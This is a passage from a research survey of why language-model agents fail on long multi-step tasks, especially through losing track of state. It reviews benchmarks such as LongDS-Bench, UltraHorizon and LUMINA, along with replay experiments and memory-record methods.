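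Hou and colleagues look for related errors in a run instead of a single cause. Their method, EDGE, learns from many runs which kinds of error tend to come before others and make them more likely. A judge labels a run once, then checks it again for errors that usually follow the ones it found. This generally helped judges recognise which kinds of error were present, but they still rarely got both the kind and the location right. The best result in the main comparison was 15.3% on general assistant tasks and 2.0% on SWE-bench.

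### Correcting a step and running it again

A researcher can see from the record of a failed run that the agent forgot a rule, but not whether it would have succeeded if it had remembered. A stronger test is to go back to the suspected step, change one thing, and let the agent continue from there. Because a language model can act differently each time, the researcher has to run several continuations with the change and several without it. The difference in success rates estimates the effect of the change.

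In the invented run, a researcher could restore the files and context from before step 24, then let the agent continue several times with the original edit to `billing/dates.py` and several times with the same edit made to the `mail` copy instead. If most runs with the original edit failed and most with the replacement succeeded, the edit caused the failure. But this would not show why the agent made it. Correcting the file path would prevent the failure whether the agent had forgotten the rule, planned to break it, or typed the wrong name.

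A test for lost state would change only what the agent reads and let it choose the action. The researcher could repeat the rule about the auditors just before step 24 and count how often the agent chose the right file. Suppose it did so in nine of ten continuations with the reminder and two of ten without. Forgetting would then be a good explanation, provided that an irrelevant message of the same length did not help as much. Some doubt would remain, because a reminder can also change the behaviour of an agent that remembered the rule but was about to ignore it.

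Few studies of agent failure include a test that restores a working state in the middle of a run and continues with the same agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had language models classify 41 papers on agent failure in two separate passes. They found one paper with such a test in one pass and three in the other.

Some tools for identifying the cause of a failed run now exist. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step, reruns everything after it, and searches for the smallest change that turns failure into success. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it predicts the result of the later steps when it cannot run them. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent choose again at a given step and measures how the outcomes change, but its validation uses synthetic examples rather than ordinary failed runs.

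Other researchers plant errors in successful runs. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting one error. *AgenTracer* uses both planted errors and replays of failed runs to train a small model to find the responsible step. Planted errors provide a reliable answer for testing a judge, but they cannot show how common lost state is, because the researchers decide how many errors of each kind to plant.

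*EDGE* tests causes more directly, by repairing errors. To test a suspected link between two kinds of error, Hou and colleagues had a language model rewrite the step containing the earlier error, then regenerated the agent's later reasoning and checked whether the second error remained. Repairing formatting errors reduced later failures in handling context. Some of what a labeller would count as lost state may therefore begin with a badly formatted message, which better memory would not prevent.

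That result needs confirmation. Hou and colleagues kept all the tool outputs from the original run, so an agent that issued a different command after a repair would still have received the old reply. Language models judged whether each repair had worked and whether the later error had disappeared. The test also measures whether one error leads to another, not whether the task succeeds.

*ChainSWE*, another of the studies that Pakhomov and Nijkamp review, changes the environment instead of the history. Agents repairing a series of bugs in the same software fixed 58.9% of them when each repair began from a correct copy of the code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work. This is a large effect of earlier mistakes, but the mistakes are in the code on disk, so an agent could inherit them even if it remembered everything it had done.

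Replay can also mislead if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of the agent so that any difference had to come from the environment. All the restored copies of a state behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

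All 24 states had the same final score even before the correction, so a researcher who compared only final scores would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether such differences change what a language model does next.

Where the replay starts also matters. If the researcher restored the rule about the auditors at step 26, the agent would know not to touch `billing` but would find the folder already changed. It might fail for that reason alone, so a fair test of whether forgetting caused the failure has to start before step 24.

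## Benchmarks built around changing state

Lost state causes a much larger share of failures on benchmarks where the main difficulty is keeping track of changing facts than it does in ordinary bug-fixing. On the most detailed of these benchmarks, lost state could directly account for up to 35% of one model's wrong answers and up to 46% of another's. The published figures are 52% and 69%, but they include answers that were wrong only because an earlier answer was wrong.

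*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 68 data-analysis tasks built from notebooks posted on Kaggle, a data-science competition website. In each task, a user sends the agent about 33 successive requests about the same data files. The agent answers by writing and running Python code, and the variables it creates stay available for later requests. The benchmark has 2,225 requests in total, each with a reference answer.

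Many requests change the analysis. An *update* replaces a definition from then on, such as raising the cutoff for a "high-activity user" from 10 sessions to 20. A *counterfactual* changes something for one request only. A *rollback* is a request for a result under an earlier version of the analysis. Some requests combine several of these operations. On average, a request depends directly on about three earlier ones, and the most distant of these is 11 requests back.

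### The Netflix task

One task is a 36-request search for promising markets in data on Netflix's films and shows. The first request is to build tables from the raw files, and the second is to use them to pick candidate markets. The third is to explain what contributed to the candidates' scores, which the agent should do from its existing results without redoing the analysis.

In request 18, the agent must recompute the scores for long films from requests 16 and 17 with a different length cutoff, which applies to that request only. If the agent overwrites the variable that holds the cutoff and forgets to restore it, later results will be wrong.

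Request 24 is harder because the agent has to combine a current list with an old set of scores. It concerns the top markets from request 23, but the agent needs their scores from request 12, before the analysis introduced a penalty for director concentration. The comparison isolates the effect of that penalty.

An agent could get request 24 wrong in several ways. It might use the current scores instead of those from request 12, or forget a rule from early in the conversation about how to report results. Both errors would be new cases of lost state. The agent might also retrieve the scores from request 12 correctly when those scores were already wrong. In that case it has kept track of state and is repeating an old mistake.

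### How often agents fail

The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 48.45% across the tasks. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points from the first tenth of a task to the last, and it also varied with the kind of request.

| Model | Average | Sets up something new | Update | Counterfactual | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.5 | 52.4 | 41.1 | 36.7 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5 | 46.8 | 35.0 | 28.9 | 20.8 |
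| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 31.0 | 31.5 | 21.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.7 | 43.0 | 30.1 | 26.4 | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.0 | 35.7 | 23.9 | 19.2 | 16.8 |

The five models together were half as accurate on rollbacks as on requests that set up something new. Timing probably explains some of this gap. A rollback can only come after there is an earlier version to return to, and by then the agent may already have made mistakes that affect the answer.

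The data's subject mattered at least as much as the kind of request. GPT-5.4 answered 78% of requests correctly in education tasks and 28% in business tasks, although both require agents to track changing state. Xu and colleagues link the low scores in business and geoscience to more complex data preparation and statistics. If they are right, many failures come from the difficulty of the analysis itself.

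Strict scoring also increases the effect of early errors. An answer counts as correct only if every requested value matches the reference, and numbers must match exactly unless the reference allows a tolerance. A small error in request 2 can therefore make a long series of later answers wrong.

### What the headline figure counts

Xu and colleagues had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, examine 3,207 wrong answers from 33 tasks. For each answer, Codex compared the tested agent's code with the reference code and chose a primary cause of the failure. The researchers grouped three of the possible causes as "long-horizon errors", which made up between 52% of failures for GPT-5.4 and 69% for Kimi K2.6.

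A *context memory error* means the agent forgot a rule or definition from earlier in the conversation. A *state management error* means it selected, updated or restored the wrong version of a result. A *cascade error* means it handled the current request correctly but relied on an earlier result that was already wrong. The narrow count of lost state includes context memory and state management errors. It excludes cascade errors because the original mistake could have been anything, including a coding bug.

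Cascades were the largest of the three groups of long-horizon errors, and context memory errors (forgotten rules) were the smallest. If this order holds for each model, cascades make up at least a third of its long-horizon errors. The other two groups, which are new cases of lost state, then account for at most 35% of GPT-5.4's failures and 46% of Kimi K2.6's, and forgotten rules alone for at most 17% and 23%.

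Excluding cascades from the total as well is another way to remove the inherited errors. Lost state then makes up at most 42% of GPT-5.4's remaining errors and at most 60% of Kimi K2.6's. The true shares are lower if cascades make up more than a third of the long-horizon errors.

Even so, the ceilings are far above the 1.2% of mistakes that Rahman and colleagues assigned to memory in coding and terminal runs. Part of the difference comes from labelling rules. Xu and colleagues told Codex to prefer "state management" over "coding" when an agent used the wrong table or an outdated version. Rahman and colleagues' judge might well have labelled the same error "wrong target".

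Some of the state management errors may not come from lost state either. An agent can remember every earlier version and still choose the wrong one because it misunderstands which one the user means. When people labelled 200 of the errors without seeing Codex's labels, theirs matched 81.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.75. Agreement was weaker on the less common error types.

A second study, *StateGuard* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), measured inherited error without asking a judge to identify causes. It ran newer models on the same benchmark and compared requests that depended on at least one wrong earlier answer with those that did not. The error rate was 55 percentage points higher in the first group for GPT-5.5 and 63 points higher for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These differences somewhat overstate the effect of inheritance, because a difficult dataset will cause errors in both early and late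 requests even if none is passed on.

### Having the facts but using the wrong version

Agents were found to pick the wrong version of a result more often than they forget rules. A larger context window does little to fix the more common error, because an agent can have two sets of scores in its context and still use the wrong one.

In an example from Liao and colleagues, an agent calculates the return on an investment in a company. The user revises the cost of goods sold to 0.62, but the agent keeps using intermediate results derived from the old figure. The agent has received the new figure but has failed to keep track of which results depend on it.

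Liao and colleagues built StateGuard to prevent this. A second, smaller model monitors the agent and records its constraints, the versions of its variables, and how each stage depends on earlier ones. The model can also inspect the agent's code and run its own checks. If it finds an inconsistency, it reports the problem to the agent, and the harness can delete the faulty variables before the agent tries again.

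StateGuard raised the average scores of the four strongest models by 7.0 to 9.5 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved from 44.5% to 54.1%. With a second model that kept free-form notes, it scored 43.2%, slightly lower than with no help.

StateGuard also checks the agent's work, so better version tracking may not explain the whole gain. It raised the same four models' scores by 3.4 to 9.0 points on the hard questions in DABstep, another benchmark, where the questions are separate and involve no updates or rollbacks. These gains are a little smaller on average, but they suggest that much of the improvement comes from catching ordinary mistakes.

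The test setup can also affect scores as much as StateGuard does. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32.0% in Xu and colleagues' tests and 44.5% in Liao and colleagues' tests without StateGuard. The two teams seem to average scores slightly differently, but this explains little of the gap.

### Clearing the agent's variables

Xu and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent loses its variables but keeps the conversation. They cleared GPT-5.4's Python session once during each task and compared its later answers with those from an uninterrupted run. Accuracy rose slightly on tasks where the uninterrupted run had answered 70% or less of the later requests correctly, and fell sharply on the rest. They conclude that a reset can help by removing faulty variables but also destroys useful ones.

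Some of this pattern would probably have appeared even if the reset had no effect, because the researchers grouped the tasks by the same scores they used as the baseline. A task that scores unusually low or high in one run tends to score closer to its average in the next. This may fully explain the small gains. The large losses are stronger evidence of a real effect, and they suggest that agents rely heavily on saved variables and have trouble rebuilding them from the conversation.

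### When agents have to discover the rules

In LongDS-Bench the user tells the agent each new rule, but in *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) agents have to discover the rules by experiment and keep track of what they have learned. In one of its three environments, the agent moves around a grid of 100 squares, some marked with letters from A to E. Each letter has a hidden effect. For example, an agent that lands on A gains two points if the number of steps taken so far is divisible by three, and otherwise loses one. In the other two, agents work out how a program transforms strings of letters, or how an alien species inherits its traits.

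The harness kept only the latest 200 messages in the agent's context, although agents could save notes and reread them. If each tool call adds two messages, a run reaches the limit after about 100 calls. With a fixed number of experiments, the models averaged 54 to 99 calls, so most of these runs probably lost little or nothing from the context. Scores were still low, and human participants did better.

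Longer runs did cross the limit, but they didn't reliably produce better results. GLM-4.5's score on the grid peaked at 7.3 out of 100 with 125 steps and fell to 6.6 with 150. In the genetics environment, it did best with the smallest budget, 25 experiments. Luo and colleagues report better results when the harness cleared the whole conversation as it approached the limit and told the agent to reread its notes. Either the shorter context or the reminder to use the notes could explain this, so the test doesn't show whether the agent had been failing because its context was crowded or because information was missing from it.

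Luo and colleagues also tried to separate task length from the difficulty of finding a rule. They varied the number of letters on the grid from one to five and let GLM-4.5 explore without limit. Its score fell from 34.4% with one hidden rule to 5.6% with five, and they conclude that task length could be the main bottleneck.

Their own numbers give less support to this conclusion than the percentages suggest, because each score is divided by the number of rules available.

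| Hidden rules | Reported score | Average number of rules found per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 14.1% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 9.37% | 0.28 |
| 4 | 7.03% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 5.62% | 0.28 |

When the number of rules to find rose from two to five, the agent found the same number per run, so the percentage fell only because there were more to find. If the agent had become more confused as the task grew, it would probably have found fewer. It may instead have settled for the first rules it found. It also failed about two-thirds of the time when there was only one rule to find, which suggests that it has trouble working out even a single rule.

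Luo and colleagues read the runs and traced the failures to two root causes. One is "in-context locking", in which an agent commits to an early assumption or strategy and doesn't revise it. This is almost the opposite of forgetting. The other is a lack of basic abilities, which groups memory with reasoning, planning and tool use. Lost state falls partly under the second cause, but the grouping doesn't separate out its share of the failures.

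Some agents also stopped too soon. When DeepSeek-V3 was allowed to end its runs in the genetics environment, its average number of tool calls fell from 71 to 12. Its score rose slightly, so the extra experiments had helped little.

### Successive changes to one codebase

Agents that must keep changing the same software should face similar problems, but there is less evidence on why they fail. ChainSWE, for example, measured how much building on earlier mistakes in the code hurt performance, but not whether forgetting had caused those mistakes.

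Liao and colleagues also tested agents on DAComp-DE, a benchmark in which agents build or modify data-processing projects with more than 4,000 lines of code in over 30 files. When GPT-5.5 built a project, it scored 62.1 on the individual components but only 24.7 on a measure that accounts for failures passed from one component to the next. As in LongDS-Bench, a few faulty components can spoil much of the work that depends on them.

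The scores for modifying an existing project are harder to interpret. The four strongest models scored between 14.7 and 19.4. DataMind, a specialised data-analysis agent that answered 2.5% of LongDS-Bench requests correctly, scored 14.6. Such a small gap between very different agents suggests that this score is little help in explaining why the stronger ones fail.

### How the choice of tasks affects the share

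LongDS-Bench was also designed to require memory. Reviewers rewrote requests that depended too weakly on earlier ones, and the team discarded tasks where rewriting didn't fix the problem. The team then removed some restatements of earlier filters and definitions, checking that each answer could still be worked out. For example, a request might say "the same users" instead of "high-activity users, meaning those with at least 20 sessions," so the agent has to remember the definition. Running the agents with and without these restatements would have shown how many failures came from removing them.

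The mix of requests in a benchmark can strongly affect how much each type of request contributes to total failures. Rollbacks, which ask an agent to restore an earlier version of its work, make up about 18% of requests in LongDS-Bench. Agents fail 78% of them, so they account for roughly 23% of all failures. If only 2% of requests were rollbacks and the failure rates stayed the same, they would account for about 3%. Someone counting failures could then easily conclude that rollbacks were a minor problem, even though agents would be no better at them.

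LongDS-Bench therefore gives a good idea of how often agents fail when they must keep track of a changing analysis. But neither it nor UltraHorizon measures how often real users change a definition, return to an earlier version, or refer to something without restating it. Those rates are also needed to estimate how much lost state contributes to failure in ordinary work.

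## Experiments that give the agent the correct state or plan

*LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on three small games. Averaged over its published results, the models succeeded about 38% of the time without help, 50% when given a correct summary of the current state at every step, 51% when given a correct hint about what to do next, and 63% when given both. These averages suggest that lost state and bad planning mattered about equally overall, but the balance varied a great deal from one game to another.

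An *oracle intervention* gives an agent perfect help with one skill and measures how much success rises. When researchers supply the correct state, any increase in success shows how many failures the correct state would have prevented. A judge's label of "lost state", by contrast, is an opinion about what went wrong. Correcting a single step and replaying the run tests one suspected mistake, but an oracle helps at every step, so it also covers runs that failed gradually and have no decisive mistake to correct.

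The result still depends on how researchers intervene. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) identifies decisive events by removing them, and warns that correcting or swapping events would pick out different ones. When researchers give the agent the correct state, the result also depends on whether they add it to a long history or replace the history with it.

### Three games and three kinds of help

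Most real tasks have many good solutions, so nobody can write out the best next step for every situation an agent might reach. Rakhsha and colleagues built games in which a program can compute the current state and a best action at any moment.

In ListWorld, the agent gets a list of numbers and must remove some of them, one at a time, by giving their positions. It must work from left to right and cannot undo a removal. Suppose the list is 9911, 1545, 5555, 2167, 9653, 3029, and the agent must keep only 1545 and 2167. Positions count from zero, so it first removes 9911 at position 0. The remaining numbers shift left, which moves 5555 from position 2 to position 1. If the agent still uses position 2, it deletes 2167 and fails the task. This is a case of lost state in which the agent updates the state wrongly, even though the original list and all the removals are in its context.

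In TreeWorld, the agent searches a tree for a node with a particular value. It can ask for the children of any node it knows, and it must track which nodes it has already opened. In GridWorld, it crosses a square grid to a goal within a limited number of moves, avoiding holes that each use up three extra moves.

The planning oracle adds a hint about the next step, such as asking for the children of an unopened node. The state oracle adds a summary of the current state, such as the agent's location. History pruning deletes all earlier steps and rewrites the task as if it began from the current state. Pruning is possible only with the state summary, so the three kinds of help give six possible configurations. The program computed all this help from information the agent already had.

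The table gives success rates, averaged over all task lengths, for four sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba. Task lengths ranged from 2 to 20 removals in ListWorld, 5 to 60 nodes in TreeWorld and 1 to 60 moves in GridWorld.

| Game | Model size (billion parameters) | No help | Plan | State | State and plan | State, no history | State and plan, no history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
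| ListWorld | 4 | 12% | 12% | 18% | 21% | 29% | 30% |
| | 8 | 12% | 15% | 21% | 23% | 35% | 51% |
| | 14 | 12% | 14% | 19% | 29% | 62% | 70% |
| | 32 | 17% | 19% | 30% | 33% | 53% | 64% |
| TreeWorld | 4 | 24% | 34% | 29% | 37% | 54% | 72% |
| | 8 | 20% | 36% | 25% | 51% | 46% | 58% |
| | 14 | 63% | 81% | 85% | 96% | 79% | 87% |
| | 32 | 49% | 65% | 93% | 97% | 66% | 82% |
| GridWorld | 4 | 38% | 75% | 43% | 86% | 43% | 81% |
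| | 8 | 51% | 70% | 80% | 95% | 81% | 69% |
| | 14 | 81% | 91% | 66% | 94% | 59% | 71% |
| | 32 | 73% | 96% | 88% | 98% | 76% | 81% |

### What the help was worth

Rakhsha and colleagues conclude that planning help improves results consistently, while the value of other help depends on the game and the model. Their data support the claim about planning, since the hint raised success in 34 of 36 comparisons between otherwise identical setups. But the state summary was nearly as consistent, raising success in 23 of 24. The size of the gains varied. In ListWorld, the hint alone added at most three points, while the state summary added 6 to 13. In GridWorld, the hint added 10 to 37 points.

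Larger models tended to gain more from the state summary. In TreeWorld, it added 5 points for the two smaller models, 22 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 44 for the 32-billion-parameter model. This comparison is slightly unfair because a stronger model has fewer failures left to fix, so Rakhsha and colleagues also matched difficulty across models by giving the larger ones longer tasks, and found the same pattern.

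Deleting the history made the largest difference in ListWorld. With the correct list in its context, the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded 19% of the time when the old steps were also there and 62% when they were removed. It seems to have had trouble using the correct list alongside outdated information. Adding the list to the history prevented 8% of this model's failures, while replacing the history with the list prevented 57%, so the share of failures attributed to lost state depends heavily on how researchers supply the correct state. The 57% figure may overstate the effect of lost state, because replacing the history also turns one long task into a series of very short ones.

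In TreeWorld, deleting the history helped the two smaller models and hurt the two larger ones. The larger models evidently got something useful from the old steps, even though the summary contained everything they needed to choose well.

Some results are hard to explain as the repair of a single skill. GPT-4o, which Rakhsha and colleagues tested only on ListWorld, succeeded 68% of the time without help, 28% with the planning hint, and 83% with both the hint and the state summary. The hint describes the list the model should produce next, and it may have confused GPT-4o because the model had lost track of the current list. In GridWorld, the state summary raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 51% to 80% but lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's from 81% to 66%. According to the game's instructions, the agent receives its new position after every move, so the summary may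 have added little new information. If so, the models were probably reacting to the wording or layout of the prompt.

With the correct state, a correct hint and no history to distract them, the four models still failed 30% to 70% of ListWorld tasks. They only had to read the current list, count positions and follow the hint about what to do next.

Rakhsha and colleagues also measured step accuracy, the share of steps at which the agent took one of the best available actions. For the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models, step accuracy was higher than the success rate and stayed above 60% even at task lengths where the models almost never succeeded. In ListWorld, a single wrong removal fails the task.

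These results come mainly from fairly small models with their "thinking" mode switched off, because it hit token limits in early trials. The models still wrote some reasoning before each action, but less than thinking mode produces. The games also leave out much of what goes wrong in real work, since they need no outside knowledge and offer only a few simple commands. The shares of failure found here therefore don't carry over to software repair or office tasks.

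### When two causes overlap

The gains from giving an agent the correct state and from giving it a correct plan may not add up to its total failure rate. Suppose a task needs both, and an agent has the correct state in 80% of runs and a correct plan in 70%, independently. It then succeeds in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of runs and fails in 44%. Giving it only the correct state raises success to 70%, a gain of 14 percentage points, and giving it only a correct plan raises success to 80%, a gain of 24 points. The two gains add up to 38 points, 6 fewer than the failure rate.

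| State | Plan | Runs out of 100 | Help that would prevent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 56 | None needed |
| Wrong | Correct | 14 | State |
| Correct | Wrong | 24 | Plan |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Both |

Perfect state alone would prevent 14 of the 44 failures (32%), and perfect planning alone would prevent 24 (55%). The other six (14%) need both. A judge who recorded every fault in every failed run would find wrong state in 20 failures (45%) and a wrong plan in 30 (68%), which total 114% because the six failures with both faults are counted twice. Both methods are sound, but the first measures how many failures each fix would prevent, while the second measures how often each fault occurs.

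How much one kind of help adds also depends on whether the agent already has the other. In this example, perfect state adds 14 successes for an agent with ordinary planning and 20 for an agent that always plans well. Similarly, in ListWorld, the state summary added 7 points for the 14-billion-parameter model by itself and 15 points when the model also had the hint. Better planning could therefore make lost state a more important cause of failure even if agents lose state just as often.

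In other cases, the effects overlap because either kind of help would prevent the same failure. In TreeWorld, the state summary prevented 86% of the 32-billion-parameter model's failures and the planning hint prevented 31%, which adds up to more than 100%. Giving the model both prevented 94%. This is probably because the program worked out the hint from the true state. For example, a hint to report a node also reveals that the agent has found it. Some of the planning hint's measured benefit therefore comes from information about state.

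### When correct state is not enough

An agent can have an accurate description of the current state and still choose the wrong action. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested this with three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The agent had to archive every unlocked log and never touch a locked file. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job reversed one file's lock status and reported which file had changed, but not whether it was now locked. The agent had to work that out from the starting list and the reported changes, all of which stayed in its context.

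Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, did this task both with and without reasoning. Reasoning reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file that targeted a locked one from 22.8% to about 2%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the share fell from 15.2% to between 3% and 5%.

Mouseli and Moayedi then gave the models an accurate table of every file's lock and location, with reasoning still off. The table did not reproduce the benefit of reasoning. The correct state was a few lines away, so the models lacked the reasoning needed to apply it to the next command. In *LUMINA*, the models reasoned briefly before acting, which may be why the state summary usually helped them.

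Notes from earlier steps helped in some cases and hurt in others. When Qwen3-8B could not reason at the current step, keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt reduced its violations from about 5 to 1 per 100 decisions, although it also attempted fewer moves. Outdated notes led to more errors. In 75 test cases, a note correctly described a file as unlocked, but a later event locked it. Without reasoning at the current step, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when the note was in its prompt and in 10 when it was not. With the note and reasoning at the current step, it moved the file in 21 cases.

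When a model reasoned at every step, keeping its old reasoning made almost no difference in eight-turn runs. In sixteen-turn runs, keeping it lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%, so notes may help more in longer tasks. The task is tiny, and larger models might use the table better.

### Replacing the history with a record

Agents in ordinary use have no oracle, so the model has to maintain the record of state itself. In Badhe, Tiwari and Chung's *SKILL.state* (2026), the model receives only the task instructions, a structured record of the current state and the latest observation. It reasons, picks an action and proposes changes to the record. The harness checks and applies the changes, then discards the reasoning. Someone has to choose the record's fields beforehand. For InterCode CTF, a set of 100 hacking puzzles, there were five, including the ideas already tried and the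 working directory.

The main test is a simulated warehouse with 500 shelves. The agent is told when a shipment arrives or a customer orders an item, and it has to keep track of where it put things. The table compares three versions of the agent. The developers reported all the figures, and the model is Gemini 3 Flash unless the row lists another. The warehouse scores are the share of actions that were correct, so they are higher than the share of flawless runs would be.

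| Test | Full history | Full history and state record | State record only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, 10 steps | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Warehouse, 100 steps | 84% | 91% | 94% |
| Warehouse, 200 steps | 74% | 88% | 94% |
| Warehouse, 100 steps, Gemma-4-31B | 21% | 42% | 42% |
| Warehouse, 100 steps, Qwen3-8B | 15% | 31% | 34% |
| InterCode CTF | 43.2% | 41.8% | 54.2% |
| τ-Bench, retail | 48.2% | 51.7% | 58.3% |
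| τ-Bench, airline | 21.8% | 28.1% | 32.4% |

A gain from SKILL.state could come from better state or simply from a shorter context. The version with both the history and the record helps separate these explanations. In the warehouse at 200 steps, this version scored 14 points higher than the full-history agent even though its prompts were longer on average, so a shorter context can't explain that gain. Removing the history added another 6 points. With Gemma-4-31B at 100 steps, adding the record doubled the score and removing the history added nothing. That result is less clear-cut because the prompts with both were also about a quarter shorter than the full-history agent's.

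On the hacking puzzles, adding the record to the history did not help, and results improved only when the record replaced the history. This suggests that the shorter context helped, but the agent with only the record may also have maintained it more carefully. That agent had to keep its record up to date or lose the information, while the agent with both was told to update its record "if necessary". With 100 puzzles, a gap of 11 or 12 points could also be partly luck.

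τ-Bench, in which agents serve simulated customers under company rules, gives a further clue. In its retail tasks, SKILL.state had the longest average prompt of the versions tested and still scored highest. Shorter prompts can't explain that result.

Badhe and colleagues also compared SKILL.state with three other ways of keeping the prompt to roughly the same length. At 100 warehouse steps, SKILL.state scored 94%, a summary with a strict length limit scored 52%, a tool that deletes predictable words scored 22%, and keeping only the latest turns scored 18%. The agent with its full history scored 84%, better than all three alternatives. Cutting the context clearly does harm when it removes facts the agent will need. That harm is especially large in the warehouse task, because filling an order often depends on where the agent put an item many steps earlier.

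Irrelevant messages mattered less once the agent had a record. When the researchers added 50 of them to every turn, such as robot battery levels, the full-history agent scored 53%. The agents with a record scored 98%, including the one that still had all the irrelevant messages in its context.

The comparison with ordinary summaries in the long warehouse runs is weaker, because summarising didn't shorten the prompts as compaction normally does. The summarising agent scored 84% at 200 steps, but its prompts averaged about 84,000 characters, compared with 48,000 for the agent that kept everything.

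Keeping a record can also cause the loss of state it is meant to prevent. In 68% of the errors logged for Gemma-4-31B at 100 steps, the model had overwritten or dropped parts of the record while updating it. Badhe and colleagues also point out a more basic limit. If the model doesn't recognise that an observation will matter later, it never writes it down, and the original text is gone. In the invented run about the shop's emails, an agent might have recorded which `dates.py` to edit and left out the sentence about the auditors.

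### Summaries, notes and missing knowledge

Compaction has the same weakness. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) contains a template for what a summary should keep. The summary must state the task and any explicit limits on its scope, then list finished actions with the results that matter, followed by unfinished or blocked actions. A table records facts, such as whether the agent has logged in to an app, and the evidence for them. If the task is complete, the summary includes an instruction to stop. Yue's instruction to OpenClaw to wait for her approval would have belonged under the limits on scope, provided that the model writing the summary recognised it as a limit.

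In tests closer to ordinary work, the benefit of managing the agent's history has depended on the task. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* found that the choice of method for doing this made little difference on SWE-bench, while Liao and colleagues' StateGuard raised scores on LongDS-Bench. An agent can usually reopen code it has forgotten, but if it has confused two versions of an analysis, it may not notice that anything is missing.

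There is little comparable evidence on missing knowledge. *LUMINA* puts everything the agent needs to know into the prompt, and every version of the agent in SKILL.state's tests received the same instructions. Song and colleagues' tool changes in *Aegis* supplied some missing information, but only together with other kinds of help. The closest test is Pitre and colleagues' experiment with debating agents, in which access to documents roughly halved the failure rate. That effect is larger than most of the effects of supplying state in *LUMINA*, but the questions were chosen to require outside facts, just as the warehouse was built to require memory.

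## Tests of simple execution over many steps

Language models make mistakes on long tasks even when they have all the knowledge they need and only have to follow a plan they are given. In the best-known test, models looked up numbers and added pairs almost perfectly but could not keep a running total correct for long. This is good evidence that keeping track of state is hard in itself. But most of the evidence comes from models that had to answer without reasoning first, and reasoning removes much of the problem.

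### Keeping a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model gets one or more words, looks up their values, adds them to a running total and reports the new total. In one example, the first two words, "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), give a total of 57. The next two, "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), bring it to −39. The dictionary supplies all the knowledge the task needs, and the words given at each turn supply the plan.

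The main experiment used one word per turn, and models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. It tested two families of open models, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion). All except the two 4-billion-parameter models were almost always right on the first turn, but the share of runs without a mistake then fell quickly. Even for Qwen3-32B, which did best, it fell below half within 15 turns. With a constant 1% error rate, that would take about 69 turns.

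Larger models in both families kept going for clearly more turns. This is a little surprising, because the task needs no extra knowledge and even the mid-sized models could do a single turn almost perfectly.

Early mistakes do not explain the whole decline. Sinha and colleagues also measured *turn accuracy*, which is how often the model changed its own last total by the right amount. If a model reports 60 instead of 57 and then adds 10 to get 70, the second turn counts as correct. Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on, so the models were making new errors more often.

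### Which part of the task fails

Sinha and colleagues then tested the parts of the task separately. Models returned a word's value almost perfectly turn after turn, and they did equally well at adding two numbers they had just received. But when a model was given each number directly, instead of looking it up from a word, and added it to its own running total, accuracy slowly declined. Sinha and colleagues conclude that managing state is the main source of error.

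Models kept the running total much better when they did not also have to look up a word, so much of the difficulty comes from doing both at once. The totals also usually reach the hundreds after 100 turns, which may make the later additions harder than those in the separate addition test.

Nothing drops out of the context in this task, since the model's last answer contains the previous total. If a failure here counts as lost state, it is the kind in which the model updates the state incorrectly.

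### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Turn accuracy might fall because a longer context makes every answer harder, or because the model's own past mistakes lead to new ones. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. The Qwen3 and Gemma models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even with a fully correct history, which is an effect of length. Their accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model becomes more likely to err because its context contains its own earlier errors.

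Increasing model size reduced the effect of length but not self-conditioning. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but got steadily worse as more errors were planted in it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that because language models are trained to produce the likeliest continuation of a text, they may continue a record full of wrong totals with another wrong total.

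If that is right, better memory could make things worse because it would preserve the mistakes. Removing old turns from the context helped Gemma 3 12B last longer, but that remedy suits this task unusually well because only the latest total matters.

Asking models to recheck their totals at every turn helped less. The Gemma models improved at first, then filled their context windows with the extra text and did worse. Qwen3 models in thinking mode gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

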